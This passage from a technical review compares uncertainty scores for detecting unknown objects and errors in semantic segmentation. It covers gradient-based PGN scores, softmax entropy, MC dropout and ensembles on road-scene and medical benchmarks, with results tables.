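The middle factor is the exponential of a known quantity, the Rényi entropy of order one half. Rényi entropies are a family of measures that includes Shannon entropy as the special case of order 1:

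H_q(p) = 1/(1 − q) × log Σₖ pₖ^q

Setting q = 0.5 gives 2 log Σₖ √pₖ, and its exponential is (Σₖ √pₖ)². This factor is 1 for a certain prediction and C for a uniform prediction over C classes, so it acts as an effective number of classes. Maag and Riedlinger interpret the score as the size of a gradient. The formula as printed multiplies an entropy-like measure of the output by the size of the features.

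The table applies both formulas to the two three-class predictions used earlier, (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). It leaves out the constant (C − 1)/C, which doesn't affect the ranking.

| Exponent q | Printed, confident | Printed, unsure | Standard, confident | Standard, unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 2.99 | 3.30 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.08 |

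At q = 0.5, the printed term is larger for the unsure prediction, while the standard term is much larger for the confident one. This explains the apparent conflict with GradNorm, which uses the same label but takes the standard derivative, and so treats high values as a sign of ID inputs.

Maag and Riedlinger choose the uniform label because it yields the average of the gradients for the individual classes, which they expect to be large on OOD data, where all labels are similarly unlikely. But the individual gradients point in different directions and can cancel. If the prediction is uniform, the true average at the last layer is exactly zero.

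The exponent controls how strongly the printed score depends on the output. In general, its output factor is

(Σₖ pₖ^q)^(1/q) = exp( (1 − q)/q × H_q(p) )

The multiplier (1 − q)/q is 9 at q = 0.1 and 1 at q = 0.5. At q = 1 it is zero and only the feature norm remains, because the probabilities always add up to 1. At q = 2 it is −0.5, so the output factor is larger for confident predictions.

### The effect of the exponent

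Maag and Riedlinger tested every exponent with the segmentation network DeepLabv3+, trained on Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes. They used two backbones (the part of the network that extracts features), WideResNet38 and SEResNeXt50. The table gives results in percent for WideResNet38 on the filtered LostAndFound test set. OOD pixels are the positive class, and high scores indicate OOD throughout.

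| Exponent q | Multiplier (1 − q)/q | PGN-uni AuPRC | PGN-uni FPR95 | PGN-oh AuPRC | PGN-oh FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 47.1 | 21.8 | 49.5 | 21.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.33 | 64.8 | 13.5 | 64.9 | 15.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 69.3 | 9.8 | 64.9 | 18.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 57.7 | 10.1 | 44.3 | 25.1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 8.1 | 100.0 | 11.5 | 30.6 |

PGN-uni's results are consistent with the printed formula. It works best when output and features both contribute, gets worse when only the features contribute, and fails when the output factor reverses. Its FPR95 of 100% at q = 2 is worse than the 95% expected from random scores. PGN-oh also has a low AuPRC at q = 2, but its FPR95 of 30.6% indicates that its direction did not reverse, so a high exponent is harmful for some other reason as well.

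If Maag and Riedlinger ran the printed formula, the row for q = 1 shows how well the feature norm works alone, without the softmax output or a gradient. On RoadAnomaly21, q = 1 gave PGN-uni its highest AuPRC with both backbones (45.2% and 47.4%), ahead of q = 0.5 (36.7% and 42.8%), the value they chose for the benchmark.

The feature norm was useless on Fishyscapes LostAndFound, a relabelled version of the LostAndFound images, where AuPRC at q = 1 was 0.8% with WideResNet38. This is probably because the filtered LostAndFound test counts only road pixels as normal, while the Fishyscapes version also counts the rest of the scene. Obstacles may well have larger feature norms than bare asphalt, but not larger than buildings or cars. This can't fully explain the poor results, since RoadObstacle21 also counts only the road as normal and AuPRC there was just 8.0%. Some of its roads are snowy or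 dirty, and those surfaces may also have large feature norms.

Maag and Riedlinger find that no exponent is best for every task, but they report a strong trend in favour of 0.3 and 0.5. In their heatmaps, q = 0.1 highlights only a few pixels of an unknown object, whereas q = 1 and q = 2 also highlight much of the background, particularly with the uniform label. The best LostAndFound result in the comparison, an AuPRC of 75.1%, came from PGN-oh with q = 0.3 and the SEResNeXt50 backbone. These comparisons use the same datasets as the main benchmark results, so the best exponent on any one dataset is likely to look better than it would on new data.

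### Which formula produced the results?

An error in the printed derivation may not be in the code. Two later texts repeat the formula unchanged. In the 2024 conference version, Maag and Riedlinger describe the result as the correct backpropagation gradient. Riedlinger's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Methods and Applications of Uncertainty Quantification for Object Recognition*, includes the full derivation. Riedlinger, who implemented the gradient computation, explains in the thesis that these equations replace automatic differentiation at each pixel, which suggests that the code follows the printed formula.

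Both formulas predict some deterioration at high exponents, so the fall in AuPRC there does not distinguish between them. The three-class example exaggerates their difference. With the 19 classes of Cityscapes, the standard term at q = 0.5 is 26.0 for a certain prediction and 27.4 for an even split between two classes, so it too can rise slightly with uncertainty. At q = 2, it falls from 0.97 to 0.67 in the same comparison.

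It is better to compare the two labels at q = 0.1. Suppose one pixel has a top probability of 0.99 and another has 0.6, with each pixel's remaining probability spread evenly over the other 18 classes. The table shows how many times larger the output term is for the pixel at 0.6.

| Auxiliary label | Printed formula | Standard derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | 40 | 40 |
| Uniform | 28 | 0.58 |

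The choice of label hardly affects the score at this exponent under the printed formula, but the two labels have opposite effects under the standard derivative. The measured results were almost the same for both labels. On the four OOD datasets, AuPRC with WideResNet38 was 49.5%, 8.0%, 23.9% and 28.2% for the predicted class, and 47.1%, 7.2%, 23.0% and 27.6% for the uniform label. The SEResNeXt50 results were just as close.

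The results for detecting ordinary errors on Cityscapes support the same conclusion. Maag and Riedlinger used the area under the sparsification error curve (AuSE), which compares removing pixels in order of uncertainty with removing the worst predictions first, so lower is better. With WideResNet38, softmax entropy scored 0.064. PGN-uni was nearly as good at q = 0.1, where the multiplier was 9, scoring 0.078. Its score then worsened to 0.34, 0.59, 0.74 and 0.81 as the exponent rose and the multiplier fell. There is little reason to expect a true gradient with a uniform label to behave like entropy at q = 0.1.

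This makes it likely, but not certain, that the printed formula produced the published numbers. At very small exponents, the feature norm also varies enormously between pixels and could conceivably dominate both labels' scores. Comparing the output of Maag and Riedlinger's released code with automatic differentiation for a single pixel would settle the question.

If the printed formula was run, PGN-uni's results are evidence for multiplying an entropy by a feature norm rather than for using gradients. This is much like the gradient-free products that Igoe and colleagues tested on image classifiers. The benchmark results hold either way, since a score can detect unknown objects whatever its derivation.

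### Gradients from the second-to-last layer

Maag and Riedlinger also computed gradients one layer further back. In their network this layer is a 3×3 convolution, followed by batch normalisation (a rescaling of each feature) and a ReLU. The logits at a pixel depend on a patch of nine pixels, but the gradient still factorises. One factor is the patch of incoming features. The other is the output vector s, passed back through the last layer's weights, rescaled, and set to zero wherever the ReLU was inactive. This layer also needs no separate backward pass per pixel.

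The results were much worse. The table shows the best AuPRC over all five exponents on LostAndFound, in percent.

| Backbone and label | Last layer | Second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet38, predicted class | 64.9 | 10.9 |
| WideResNet38, uniform | 69.3 | 0.7 |
| SEResNeXt50, predicted class | 75.1 | 10.4 |
| SEResNeXt50, uniform | 75.0 | 0.5 |

On Fishyscapes LostAndFound, scores from second-to-last-layer gradients reached at most 2.0%, compared with up to 28.3% for the last layer. Maag and Riedlinger conclude that deeper gradients contain less information, and note that Huang and colleagues had found the same in image classification.

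The uniform-label results only weakly support that conclusion. Their FPR95 on LostAndFound was between 98.8% and 100%, which suggests a reversed score more than an uninformative one. Both formulas can produce this reversal because the weights of one class dominate the vector passed back when the network is confident, while the weights of several classes partly cancel when it is unsure. Treating low values as OOD might have worked better.

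The predicted-class results have a different weakness. If the code used the printed formula, the experiment did not measure the true gradient of this layer, because the vector passed back lacks the predicted class's own term, −(1 − MSP) times that class's weights. The missing coefficient is as large in magnitude as all the others combined. In the last layer, the omission affects only the size of the output vector, but in this layer it also changes which features the score depends on.

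## Which score best finds unknown objects in segmented images?

PGN-uni had a higher AuPRC than softmax entropy, MSP, MC dropout and a deep ensemble on three of the four road-scene test sets that Maag and Riedlinger used. Entropy had the highest AuPRC on the fourth. The comparison with entropy is reasonably fair, but the dropout and ensemble results come from different set-ups and are a poor guide to how well those methods can perform.

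### The test sets and the protocol

All four sets contain photographs of road scenes with objects that fit none of the Cityscapes classes. Each connected region of anomalous pixels counts as one object.

| Test set | Images | Objects | Object types | Pixels that count as normal | Anomalous share of evaluated pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound, filtered | 1,043 | 1,709 | 7 | Road only | 0.8% |
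| Fishyscapes LostAndFound | 100 | 165 | 7 | Whole scene | 0.3% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 262 | 26 | Whole scene | 14% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 388 | 31 | Road only | 0.3% |

LostAndFound shows small obstacles on German roads in clear weather. Its scenes look much like those in Cityscapes, and many of its images are nearly identical frames of the same video, so it is less varied than its size suggests. Chan and colleagues removed the images in which the obstacles were children or bicycles, because Cityscapes contains both.

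RoadAnomaly21 consists of web images, mostly of animals and unusual vehicles, and its objects range from 122 to 883,319 pixels in size. For RoadObstacle21, the researchers placed objects such as stuffed toys and tree stumps on Swiss and German roads, including gravel, wet and snowy ones.

The SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark requires a method to give every pixel a score. Chan and colleagues recommend a network trained on Cityscapes but don't require one. They keep the labels of RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 private, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test images.

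The protocol also counts whole objects. It thresholds the scores, joins neighbouring flagged pixels into regions and discards very small regions (under 500 pixels for RoadAnomaly21 and under 50 for RoadObstacle21). An object counts as found if the flagged regions overlap it closely enough, and a region counts as a false alarm if too little of it lies on a real object. These counts give an F1 score:

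F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + missed + false alarms)

The reported value is an average over eleven overlap requirements, from 25% to 75%. The default procedure sets each method's pixel threshold to the value that works best on the test labels. A car on the road has no such labels, so the object-level results are somewhat optimistic for every method.

### The benchmark results

The table gives AuPRC in percent, with anomalous pixels as the positive class. The last row is the value expected from random scores.

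| Score | LostAndFound | Fishyscapes | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGN-uni | 69.3 | 26.9 | 42.8 | 16.5 |
| Softmax entropy | 52.0 | 14.0 | 31.6 | 20.6 |
| MSP | 30.1 | 5.6 | 28.0 | 15.7 |
| MC dropout | 36.8 | 14.4 | 28.9 | 4.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 2.9 | 0.3 | 17.7 | 1.1 |
| Guessing | 0.8 | 0.3 | 14.4 | 0.3 |

PGN-uni scores 11 to 17 points higher than entropy on the first three datasets and 4 points lower on RoadObstacle21. The ensemble does no better than random guessing on Fishyscapes.

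Two other detectors in the benchmark also work without outlier data, and each beats PGN-uni on at least one dataset. A score based on the Mahalanobis distance between a pixel's features and the training features reached 32.9% on Fishyscapes and 20.9% on RoadObstacle21. ODIN reached 22.1% on RoadObstacle21, slightly higher than entropy's score.

RoadObstacle21 is difficult partly because the road itself can look unfamiliar. When Chan and colleagues split the images by road surface, MSP's AuPRC was 69.3% on dark, leaf-strewn asphalt but only 2.1% on wet roads reflecting the sun. They suggest that cracks, leaves and wet surfaces can cause false alarms.

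### PGN-uni and entropy on the same network

The PGN-uni row in the table combines results from two networks. Its 42.8% on RoadAnomaly21 comes from the SEResNeXt50 backbone, and the other three figures come from WideResNet38. The entropy row uses only WideResNet38. The next table compares the two scores on WideResNet38 only, with PGN-uni first in each cell and all values in percent.

| Test set | AuPRC | FPR95 | Object-level F1 |
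|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound | 69.3 / 52.0 | 9.8 / 30.0 | 45.4 / 42.4 |
| Fishyscapes | 26.9 / 14.0 | 36.6 / 39.3 | 16.5 / 7.7 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 36.7 / 31.6 | 61.4 / 71.9 | 6.2 / 4.2 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 16.5 / 20.6 | 19.7 / 16.3 | 7.4 / 10.4 |

PGN-uni's lead on RoadAnomaly21 shrinks from 11 points to 5, but the ranking does not change. PGN-uni is better by all three measures on three sets, and entropy is better by all three on RoadObstacle21. The result doesn't depend on the exact exponent either, since PGN-uni with q = 0.3 also has a higher AuPRC than entropy on the same three sets.

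The object-level gap on LostAndFound is only 3 points, far smaller than the AuPRC gap. By the benchmark's overlap measure, PGN-uni covered 50.0% of each object on average, compared with 40.4% for entropy. But on average, 44.8% of each region it flagged lay on a real object, compared with 53.8% for entropy.

The SEResNeXt50 backbone raises PGN-uni's AuPRC to 73.8% on LostAndFound but lowers it to 22.6% on Fishyscapes and 7.4% on RoadObstacle21, so using it throughout would not show that PGN-uni is the best score.

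Entropy results vary between networks too. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation via Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty* (2025) reports an entropy baseline of 47.1% on LostAndFound and 28.4% on RoadObstacle21, compared with 52.0% and 20.6% in Maag and Riedlinger's experiment. The 8-point difference on RoadObstacle21 is twice entropy's lead over PGN-uni there.

If the published PGN-uni numbers come from the printed formula, the comparison with plain entropy suggests that multiplying by the feature norm helps in segmentation, as it did on ImageNet. But the two scores also use different kinds of entropy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feature norm.

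Entropy beat maximum softmax probability (MSP) on all four sets, by 22 points on LostAndFound, in tests on networks with the same architecture and almost the same accuracy. In image classification, the two scores usually perform about equally. The difference may be because segmentation networks often split the probability between two known classes along the border between them. Pixels there can have the same MSP as an unknown object but lower entropy.

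### Why MC dropout and the ensemble did so badly

The MC dropout and entropy rows differ in backbone as well as in the use of dropout. Chan and colleagues ran MC dropout on an older Xception backbone, which had a mean intersection over union (mIoU) of 80.3% on the Cityscapes validation images, compared with 90.3% for WideResNet38. mIoU is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes.

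The accuracy gap may be smaller than it looks. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports an mIoU of 83% for a network built on DINOv2, a much newer image encoder. The older network may have scored 90.3% because its training data included some of the validation images.

The scores also differ. Chan and colleagues used mutual information for both dropout and the ensemble. This may explain some of dropout's deficit, because mutual information did much worse than entropy in Raina and Schmah's CIFAR-10 experiment. Dropout still beat MSP on every set except RoadObstacle21.

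The ensemble is harder to judge because the benchmark paper doesn't list the ensemble's backbone, accuracy or number of members. Its score maps were also very unusual. The table shows the number of false-alarm regions on RoadAnomaly21, with a 50% overlap requirement, before and after the benchmark discards small regions.

| Score | All regions | Regions of at least 500 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 713 | 714 |
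| MC dropout | 1,391 | 1,391 |
| Deep ensemble | 1,528,861 | 1,511 |

Before filtering, the ensemble produced about 15,000 false regions per image, nearly all of them specks. Its best pixel-level F1 was 27.8%, compared with 25.2% for flagging every pixel in the dataset, so its uncertainty score barely separated anomalies from the rest of the scene.

Rounding errors might explain both the specks and the near-random ranking, though this is a guess. A segmentation network normally produces smooth maps, and averaging several of them should not create specks. But mutual information is the difference between two entropies. If the ensemble members agreed almost everywhere, these entropies would be nearly equal, and rounding errors could dominate the difference.

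The near-zero result therefore probably comes from the set-up rather than ensembling itself. If each member's entropy map were about as good as the one in the table, the entropy of the averaged prediction would probably still find unknown objects better than guessing. Scoring the same ensemble with both entropy and mutual information would show how much of the failure comes from the score.

Later papers often reprint these rows. Both 2025 works cited above list the same MC dropout result for LostAndFound, and *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation via Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty* also repeats the ensemble's 2.9%. These figures come from one experiment, so repeating them doesn't make the finding more reliable.

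### Dropout and ensembles under one protocol

*Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) compares sampling methods on MUAD, a synthetic driving dataset. All methods used U-Nets, a common type of segmentation network, trained with the same settings on 3,420 images with 15 known classes. The OOD test images contain objects from six other classes. Results are percentages averaged over three runs.

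| Method | mIoU on known classes | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 71.6 | 81.3 | 57.2 |
| MC dropout, 10 passes | 68.8 | 83.2 | 49.3 |
| Deep ensemble, 4 networks | 74.9 | 84.0 | 51.4 |
| BatchEnsemble, 4 members | 64.9 | 83.4 | 48.0 |
| MIMO, 4 members | 71.0 | 80.1 | 59.3 |

BatchEnsemble and MIMO approximate an ensemble using fewer computing resources. The members of a BatchEnsemble share most of their weights, and MIMO trains one network to make several predictions at once.

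Here the deep ensemble had the best AUROC and the best AuPRC (22.5%). Dropout had a lower FPR95 than the ensemble, even though it made the segmentation worse. BatchEnsemble had the lowest FPR95 and the least accurate segmentation, so accuracy on known classes does not reliably predict how well a method detects OOD objects.

The AUROC gains over a single network were modest, 1.8 points for dropout and 2.7 for the ensemble, and MIMO did worse than the single network. Still, the experiment shows that a properly matched ensemble can improve OOD segmentation, which makes the ensemble's collapse on SegmentMeIfYouCan look even more like a fault in that set-up. Lafage and colleagues did not include a gradient score, so their results cannot show how PGN compares with dropout or ensembles.

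A larger study, *U-SEG* (2026), reaches a similarly qualified conclusion about failure detection and calibration. It finds that MC dropout and other methods that combine several predictions are useful under many conditions, but that users must check that those conditions hold.

### Medical scans

In medical segmentation, researchers often want to know whether a whole scan is unsuitable for the network, rather than which pixels show an unknown object. They therefore need to combine the pixel scores into one number per scan.

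In *Improving Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Image Segmentation*, Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2022) studied networks that mark multiple sclerosis lesions on brain MRI. They trained the networks on 93 patients and used another 50 as ID test data. Of the 14 kinds of OOD scan, eight had artificial faults, such as noise and patient motion, and six had real changes, such as the wrong type of MRI or a brain tumour. MC dropout used 20 passes and the ensemble had five members. Both used the variance of the predictions as the score.

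Each network was trained in two versions, a binary one that marked only lesions and a multiclass one that also marked six brain regions. The table gives the mean of the published AUROC values over the 14 kinds of scan, in percent.

| Method | Binary | Multiclass | Multiclass, without truncated scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 43 | 90 | 96 |
| MC dropout | 54 | 91 | 94 |
| Deep ensemble | 59 | 94 | 96 |
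| Distance to training features | 96 | 98 | 98 |

Detection depended much more on what the network had been trained to segment than on the choice between MSP, dropout and an ensemble. Lambert and colleagues suggest that a network trained only to find lesions discards information about the rest of the brain that it would need to detect an abnormal scan.

MSP did best of the three on scans with reduced resolution, where the multiclass versions reached 94% for MSP, 88% for the ensemble and 84% for dropout. That result is not typical, as the ensemble beat MSP on MRI data from one new source (99% against 94%) and on truncated scans, which lack their top and bottom slices (67% against 15%).

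Truncation accounts for the ensemble's entire average lead over MSP. At 15%, MSP usually rated truncated scans as more certain than complete ones, probably because Lambert and colleagues averaged the uncertainty over the whole volume. Missing slices are easy to label as background, so they lower the average. *Better than Average* (2026) examines this averaging step and finds that methods that account for where the uncertainty lies improve tasks such as OOD detection. It used MC dropout for its main experiments and repeated them with MSP and deep ensembles.

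The method that measures distance to the training features worked well in both versions and needed only one network. GradNorm and PGN instead measure the size of an input's features.

In *Transformer-based out-of-distribution detection for clinically safe segmentation*, Graham, Tudosiu and colleagues (2022) found a more serious failure in networks that mark bleeding on head CT scans. They also ran the networks on scans of other organs and on MRI scans, where any detection had to be false. Whether they used softmax confidence, a five-member ensemble or five-pass dropout, the confidence of these false detections overlapped with that of correct ones on normal head scans. When they scaled the brightness of head scans, all three methods had an AUROC of 36% or less for telling correct detections from false ones, so the false detections usually had higher confidence.

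A separate model of what normal head scans look like distinguished all ten kinds of unrelated scan perfectly. It could not detect slight noise (AUROC 49%), but the segmentation networks' uncertainty worked relatively well on noisy scans, so Graham and colleagues suggest using the two together.

Sampling sometimes works on unfamiliar scans. *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound using Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) found that both entropy and mutual information rose on out-of-distribution breast ultrasound scans as the segmentation got worse.

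### How far the simple scores trail specialised methods

Several methods on the road-scene benchmark do much better than any of the simple scores, but they need extra training. Many train on outlier images, which show objects from outside the known classes. Some also use mask transformers, newer networks that predict whole regions and classify each one instead of classifying every pixel separately. The table shows the AuPRC values, in percent, that Maag and Riedlinger collected in 2023, with a dash where they list none.

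| Method | Extra requirements | LostAndFound | Fishyscapes | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGN-uni | None | 69.3 | 26.9 | 42.8 | 16.5 |
| Softmax entropy | None | 52.0 | 14.0 | 31.6 | 20.6 |
| Maximized Entropy | Outlier images | 77.9 | 44.3 | 85.5 | 85.1 |
| DenseHybrid | Outlier images | 78.7 | – | 78.0 | 87.1 |
| EAM | Outlier images, mask transformer | – | 81.5 | 93.8 | 92.9 |
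| RbA | Outlier images, mask transformer | – | – | 94.5 | 95.1 |

PGN-uni comes within 10 points of the two outlier-trained methods on LostAndFound. The gaps are much larger elsewhere, reaching 52 points on RoadAnomaly21 and 75 points between entropy and RbA on RoadObstacle21.

When each score's threshold is set to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels in RoadObstacle21, entropy wrongly flags 16.3% of the normal road, while RbA wrongly flags 0.1%. Because obstacles are rare, only about 2% of the pixels that entropy flags belong to an obstacle, compared with roughly three-quarters for RbA.

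Maximized Entropy is the most informative comparison because it uses the same score and architecture as the plain entropy baseline. The only major change is a short retraining, in which the network learns to give near-uniform predictions on outlier images from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Retraining raised AuPRC by 26 to 65 points and reduced mIoU on Cityscapes by only 1 point. On three of the four sets, the gain from retraining was far larger than the difference between entropy and PGN-uni.

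The choice of outlier images matters. The void classifier, trained on the regions of Cityscapes that have no class label, reached only 4.8% on LostAndFound, far below PGN-uni.

Outlier training also makes the test easier if the outliers resemble the test objects. COCO contains many animals, and 59 of the 100 RoadAnomaly21 images have only animals as anomalies. Chan and colleagues found that Maximized Entropy had an AuPRC of 92.2% on those images, 79.0% on images with unusual vehicles and 51.6% on images with other objects, such as cones and tents. The groups may differ in how many pixels the objects cover, which also affects AuPRC. But MSP, which had no outlier training, scored about the same on animals (25.2%) as on other objects (26.1%), so training on animals probably explains part of the gap.

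## Does a score that finds errors also find unfamiliar inputs?

A segmentation network trained on city streets can misplace the edge of a pavement or label a sloth as vegetation. Papers often use the same uncertainty score to detect both problems. Error detection ranks predictions on familiar data by how likely they are to be wrong, whereas out-of-distribution (OOD) detection should flag unfamiliar inputs. An OOD detector should therefore flag the sloth but not the pavement, even where the network mislabels the pavement.

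### Ranking errors on Cityscapes

Maag and Riedlinger tested error detection on Cityscapes validation images, using the same two networks as in their OOD experiments. They measured error with the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct one-hot label. AuSE measures how far a score's ranking of errors falls short of the ideal ranking, so a perfect ranking has an AuSE of 0. The table also gives the AuPRC for unknown objects on LostAndFound.

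| Score | AuSE, WideResNet38 | AuSE, SEResNeXt50 | LostAndFound AuPRC, WideResNet38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGN-oh, q = 2 | 0.0268 | 0.0365 | 11.5% |
| MSP | 0.0277 | 0.0327 | 30.1% |
| PGN-oh, q = 0.5 | 0.0508 | 0.0399 | 64.9% |
| Softmax entropy | 0.0642 | 0.0623 | 52.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.4543 | 0.0482 | – |
| PGN-uni, q = 0.5 | 0.5857 | 0.5617 | 69.3% |
| MC dropout | 0.7056 | 0.5867 | – |

The last column leaves out dropout and the ensemble because their OOD results come from other set-ups. The MSP figure in that column comes from a separate network of the same design.

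With WideResNet38, no gradient score was best at both ranking errors and finding unknown objects. PGN-oh at q = 2 ranked errors best but found unknown objects poorly. PGN-uni at q = 0.5, the variant that Maag and Riedlinger chose for the OOD benchmark, ranked errors far worse than plain entropy did.

But a score can do fairly well at both tasks. PGN-oh at q = 0.5 beat entropy at both and came within 5 points of PGN-uni on LostAndFound. With SEResNeXt50, PGN-oh at q = 0.1 had an AuSE of 0.0201, better than MSP's, and still reached an AuPRC of 66.6%.

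The formulas may explain why the two labels differ so much. At q = 0.5, a pixel with a top probability of 0.6 has a PGN-oh output term 4,000 times that of a pixel at 0.9999, if the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other 18 classes. Under the printed PGN-uni formula, the ratio is only 11. Differences in feature norm between familiar surfaces can therefore outweigh differences in the output term much more easily in PGN-uni. PGN-oh at q = 2 behaves like MSP because its output term is proportional to 1 − MSP when two classes share all the probability.

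The dropout and ensemble rows use mutual information, which leaves out the ambiguity at class borders, where segmentation networks make many of their mistakes. That could explain some of the poor ranking, but not why the ensemble's AuSE is nine times higher on one backbone than on the other. The WideResNet38 result is therefore a weak basis for judging ensembles in general.

Mutual information can also rank errors well. In *Confidence is Not Reliability*, Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026) ran MC dropout with 20 passes on brain tumour scans from 126 patients. They measured how well each score separated wrong voxels (three-dimensional pixels) from correct ones. The AUROC was 97.7% for entropy and 98.1% for mutual information on one network, and 97.5% and 96.9% on the other.

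### Ranking is not calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. On Cityscapes with WideResNet38, ECE was 0.0017 for MSP, 0.0019 for PGN-oh at q = 2, 0.0063 for entropy, 0.0173 for the ensemble and 0.0444 for MC dropout.

These figures make some of the scores look better than they are. Maag and Riedlinger turned gradient norms into confidences by dividing each by the largest value in the test data, so a few extreme norms can distort the scale, as in Valdenegro-Toro's low-data study. At q = 0.1, this gave an ECE of about 0.019 with WideResNet38 and 0.035 with SEResNeXt50 for both labels. Almost every pixel probably received a confidence near 100%, in which case the ECE is just the share of wrong pixels.

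An accurate network can therefore have a low ECE even when its score does little to identify misclassified pixels. With SEResNeXt50, PGN-uni at q = 0.5 had an ECE of 0.0076, close to entropy's 0.0066, despite its poor ranking.

Good ranking doesn't guarantee calibration either. Wong and colleagues' two networks ranked errors almost equally well, but their ECEs for the whole tumour were 0.232 and 0.091. The paper's main example is an ECE of 0.915 on the part of the tumour that takes up contrast dye, which is hard to reconcile with the network's average overlap score (Dice) of 0.714 there. At that overlap, more than half of the voxels in the combined predicted and true regions are correct, so even completely confident predictions would give an ECE nearer 0.45.

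### Training a second model to find mistakes

A gradient score can also be combined with other features. Maag and Riedlinger tested this on segments, which are connected regions that the network assigns to one class. The existing method MetaSeg describes each segment by its average entropy, class probabilities, size and shape. A linear model uses these features to predict whether the segment is entirely false and how well it overlaps the true region. Adding gradient features raised AUROC for detecting false segments by up to 1.02 points, and R² (the share of variance explained) for the overlap by up to 3.98 points.

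They conclude that gradients contain information that the softmax features lack. But some of the gain may come from using more summary statistics. The gradient features include variances across each segment and norms at five exponents, while MetaSeg mostly uses averages. Extra summaries of the softmax output might have helped too.

Training also makes the direction of a score unimportant, because a trained model can learn to reverse the score or combine it with the segment's shape. PGN-uni at q = 2 had the worst last-layer AuSE with WideResNet38 (0.81), yet its segment features alone reached an AUROC of 91.8%.

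*Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to networks that draw boxes around objects. An image can contain many boxes, and an ordinary loss gradient mixes them. To score one box, the method treats it as the correct label and computes the loss only over candidate boxes that overlap it and have the same class. It summarises the resulting gradients by their minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, and L1 and L2 norms. A separate model learns to predict from these numbers whether the detection is real.

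The table shows AUROC and average precision (a summary of the precision-recall curve), in percent, for telling true detections from false ones. All rows use the YOLOv3 detector. MetaDetect uses the boxes the detector produces before removing duplicates.

| Input to the second model | Pascal VOC | COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's own confidence | 90.7 / 69.6 | 83.0 / 62.3 | 96.5 / 96.9 |
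| MC dropout, 30 passes | 96.7 / 78.2 | 89.0 / 64.9 | 97.6 / 97.2 |
| Deep ensemble, 5 networks | 96.9 / 77.9 | 89.0 / 64.1 | 98.0 / 97.7 |
| Gradients | 95.8 / 78.6 | 88.1 / 69.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 |
| Dropout, ensemble and MetaDetect | 97.7 / 85.1 | 91.1 / 73.8 | 98.6 / 98.5 |
| The same plus gradients | 98.0 / 86.7 | 91.7 / 74.9 | 98.7 / 98.6 |

Gradients scored about a point lower in AUROC than the sampling methods on Pascal VOC and COCO, and matched the ensemble on KITTI. Their average precision was higher on all three datasets, by almost 5 points on COCO. Adding gradients to all the other methods raised AUROC by only 0.2 to 0.5 points, but it raised R² for predicting a box's overlap with the true object by 1.0 to 2.9 points.

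Small gains in AUROC can still matter in practice. Riedlinger and colleagues found that, at a setting that misses about 100 of KITTI's 1,152 pedestrians, adding gradients to the combined model removed roughly another 100 false detections.

This is good evidence that gradients complement sampling for error detection, but Riedlinger and colleagues did not test OOD detection. Their second model is trained on mistakes on familiar images, and what it learns may not apply to unfamiliar ones. In Oberdiek and colleagues' digit experiment, a small network trained this way did far worse than plain entropy on unfamiliar images.

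### Why the best measure depends on the task

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, give a theoretical reason to expect that the best score for finding errors will differ from the best score for finding unfamiliar inputs. They consider a system that may decline to answer on its most uncertain inputs, where the aim is a low average loss on the rest at every rejection rate. They prove that the system should reject inputs in order of expected loss, highest first. The model's own estimate of that loss is its total uncertainty, measured with the same loss function.

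If the loss counts wrong answers, this estimate is 1 minus the largest averaged probability, so it ranks inputs in the same order as MSP. For the Brier score, it is Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ), the output term of ExGrad. For logarithmic loss, it is entropy. This fits the Cityscapes results, where MSP had a lower AuSE than entropy under the Brier score. The theory assumes that the model's probabilities are roughly right, which is least likely on unfamiliar inputs.

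Total uncertainty includes ambiguity, which helps find errors because ambiguous inputs often lead to wrong answers. In OOD detection, however, ambiguity causes false alarms. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) gives an example from laser scans of streets. The entropy of a deep ensemble's prediction was high along the border between pavement and vegetation, so the detector flagged the border and missed the actual unknown object, a placard.

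Mutual information removes this kind of false alarm if the ensemble members agree about the ambiguity. But it misses an unfamiliar input if they agree on a mistake. If five networks all give an unknown animal the prediction (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), their mutual information is zero. Entropy is also low, at 0.11 nats, so neither score would flag the animal.

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in the position paper *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, add that the mutual information of an ensemble of M networks cannot exceed log M, which is 1.61 nats for five networks. This limit is probably less serious than shared mistakes, since an input reaches it only if all five networks confidently choose different classes.

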